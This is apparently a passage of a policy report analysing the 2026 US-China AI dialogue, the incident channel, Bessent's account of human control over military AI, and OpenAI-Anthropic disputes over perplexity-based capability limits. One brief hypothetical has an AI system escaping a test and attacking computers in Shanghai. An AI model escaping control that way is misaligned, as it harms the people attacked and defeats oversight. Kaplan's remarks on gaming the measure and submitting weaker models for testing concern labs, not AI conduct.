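Each government published its own account of the results. The White House released a fact sheet late on 25 September, and the Chinese foreign ministry published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day.

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
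| **Subject** | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Communication channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology super intelligence, but the Chinese ministry kept calling it AI. The difference is harmless in an agreement to talk, though it would matter in a treaty. A limit on "SI" could cover every chatbot if the term just means AI, or nothing that exists yet if it means superintelligence in the usual sense.

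Both governments described the November session as the "next" exchange, so they were presumably counting the talks before the summit as the first.

Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. The Chinese ministry did not say either. Suppose an American company's AI system escaped from a test and began attacking computers in Shanghai. A quick call could persuade Beijing that this was an accident, but only if American officials knew they were supposed to call and Chinese officials believed them.

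AI was seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list. In a separate paragraph, the ministry said the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum might eventually do more than the AI dialogue to prevent an AI-related war, since a malfunctioning weapon would first be a military emergency.

The Trump administration quickly set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". China's government was warmer, calling dialogue with the United States an "important pathway", according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

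### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". He also said the next summit would "advance" the new dialogue, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development.

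Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Three accounts of what they agreed about AI followed.

Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He then said they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

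In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that the technology "always remains under human control". The only joint decision Xinhua reported was to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

Bessent gave the most specific account on CNBC the next day. He said that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he called this a major achievement of the trip and said it had "nothing to do with competition".

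Xinhua's account contains nothing about military AI. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, since human control of weapons follows naturally from human control of AI, but the account gives Chinese generals no instructions to that effect.

The two halves of Bessent's statement also differ in scope, since the first covers "any" military decision and the second only "major" actions. A drone that chose and attacked a single truck on its own would break the first rule but probably not the second. A person could be "involved" by studying each target for an hour or by approving a hundred with one click. Neither country gives up much under the looser readings. The United States already had a Pentagon directive, first issued in 2012, that called for appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

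In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. The 2026 understanding covers much more, but its status is less certain.

### Did the November dialogue take place?

The dialogue session had not yet taken place and was due on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Officials had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

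The two governments may count the conversations in Shenzhen as the session, since Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue. By early December, neither seems to have announced a separate meeting or published a result, such as a shared testing method or a definition of an incident. Officials could have made progress in private, but the only public steps are an agreement to hold a dialogue and a later summit at which the leaders talked about AI.

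### Which grade of agreement they reached

| Result | Grade | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **AI dialogue** | Talks and hotlines | Any published result |
| **Incident channel** | Talks and hotlines | A definition of an incident, and named staff |
| **"Minimum guardrails"** | None yet | Any content |
| **Human control of military AI** | Limit without checks, on Bessent's account | Chinese confirmation, definitions and a way to check |

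The United States and China have got as far as talks and hotlines. According to the American account, they have also agreed to one limit, without verification. They have no verified limits, and neither government has announced negotiations on any.

Verifying the military understanding would be very hard. An inspector could find a button for human approval on a drone, but software can bypass the button, and an army could change the software after the inspector left.

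So the 2026 talks are good evidence against the broadest version of the second claim, that fear rules out agreement of any kind. They are weak evidence on whether race rhetoric would prevent the agreements that matter most, such as opening a data centre to a rival or stopping a training run, because neither government has had to do either.

### What pulled the other way

Xi met Trump in Shenzhen even though Washington had announced its rule on Chinese use of overseas data centres only days before and Congress was still considering the MATCH Act. Chip controls and talks at this level of ambition can evidently go on together, as the Western embargo and arms talks did in the Cold War. But the talks required Beijing to give up nothing, so it had little reason to walk away.

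Trump also spoke against regulation on the same day he endorsed minimum guardrails. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) quotes him telling foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presented the day as a clash between Trump's and Xi's approaches.

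These positions are compatible if Trump's guardrails are promises between presidents about how they will use AI. They are much harder to reconcile if the guardrails limit development, because that would mean regulating American companies, probably strictly.

### How the companies now talk about limits

AI companies have moved further than the American government, at least in what they say. In September Dario Amodei, who had earlier called substantially slowing AI development untenable, announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic. He still warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead. Sam Altman also scaled back development at OpenAI and wrote that no amount of "American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

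On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

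OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability, p, to each word that actually comes next.

- Perplexity is e raised to the power of minus the average of ln(p).

If a model gives two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A lower score means better prediction. Perplexity is appealing because it is a single number that can be compared across models and tracked as they improve.

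Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, which can make it much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a lab could stay under the limit and still build a more dangerous system.

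Kaplan's objection would be even more serious in an agreement between rival states. A lab could cheat by submitting a weaker model for testing and keeping the better one secret. Inspectors would then need to find out what else the lab had trained on its chips, which brings back the problem of monitoring data centres.

The exchange shows that people who have used the race argument can also propose limits and argue about the details. OpenAI brought up China in every proposal in its 2025 comments on the AI Action Plan, so discussing limits is a change in emphasis. But the labs have not agreed on a measure, let alone a limit. An agreement among American labs would also exclude the Chinese competitors they have often cited, unless those companies joined.

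### Why the governments began to agree

The fear of dangerous AI systems fits the content of the September agreement well. A government worried about accidents would want a channel for incidents, and the public alarm came just before the summit. ABC News quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who says both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". The modest results are consistent with this. Trump's statements are harder to explain by fear, since he had played down the need to slow AI earlier that month and did not sound frightened at the summit.

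Trade is a less dramatic explanation. Bessent was handling AI alongside tariffs, and both governments wanted to protect a trade truce. Washington also wanted more Chinese rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. An AI dialogue is something leaders can announce at a summit while giving up almost nothing. But the November talks produced no tariff changes, according to China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026). It is therefore more plausible that both sides used AI to keep the wider relationship friendly than that they exchanged AI promises for a trade deal.

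American politics may have mattered too. The September agreement followed weeks of calls for stricter AI rules from prominent people in technology and politics, ChinaTechNews reported. Trump went to Shenzhen on his first trip to Asia since the Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections, as The National's *Trump begins China visit marked by high-stakes talks on war and trade* (2026) noted. That defeat came too late to explain the September agreement, but the approaching election might explain it, since promising to keep humans in charge is an easy way to please voters without regulating anyone at home.

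Softer rhetoric is the explanation most relevant to the second claim, but it is only partly true. Trump was remarkably warm to Xi in September, despite the previous year's trade war, according to the Associated Press report published by ABC News as *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But he still talked about AI as a race, telling reporters in Ireland that month that "whoever wins with AI wins."

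Trump had softened his language about China while still describing AI as an enormous prize. The softer language may have raised trust enough for a hotline, but it would not produce limits on AI development if the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where trust alone does not help.

As with Kennedy and Reagan, the warmth may also have been a result of the decision to negotiate.

### Why one year cannot separate the explanations

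All four explanations predict roughly what happened, which was more talking and a vague promise. The causes they cite also coincided. Within a few months, models became more capable, trade negotiations resumed, an election approached and the two presidents became friendlier. Only two summits had published results on AI, and the same two men led both.

Earlier events make the 2026 talks harder still to attribute to any one cause. American and Chinese officials met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, and the two countries reached their understanding on nuclear weapons that November. Biden's administration was tightening chip controls at the time, and Trump's friendship with Xi played no part in either event. Agreements this modest may not need a special explanation.

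Future events could help show which conditions matter, especially if one changes while the others don't. The trade truce expires in January 2027, although both leaders have said they want to maintain it. If it collapsed and the AI dialogue continued, trade would look less important. If officials kept meeting after Trump and Xi fell out, the leaders' personal warmth would also look less important. An AI accident, which could happen at any time, might test the incident channel sooner by showing whether anyone answers.
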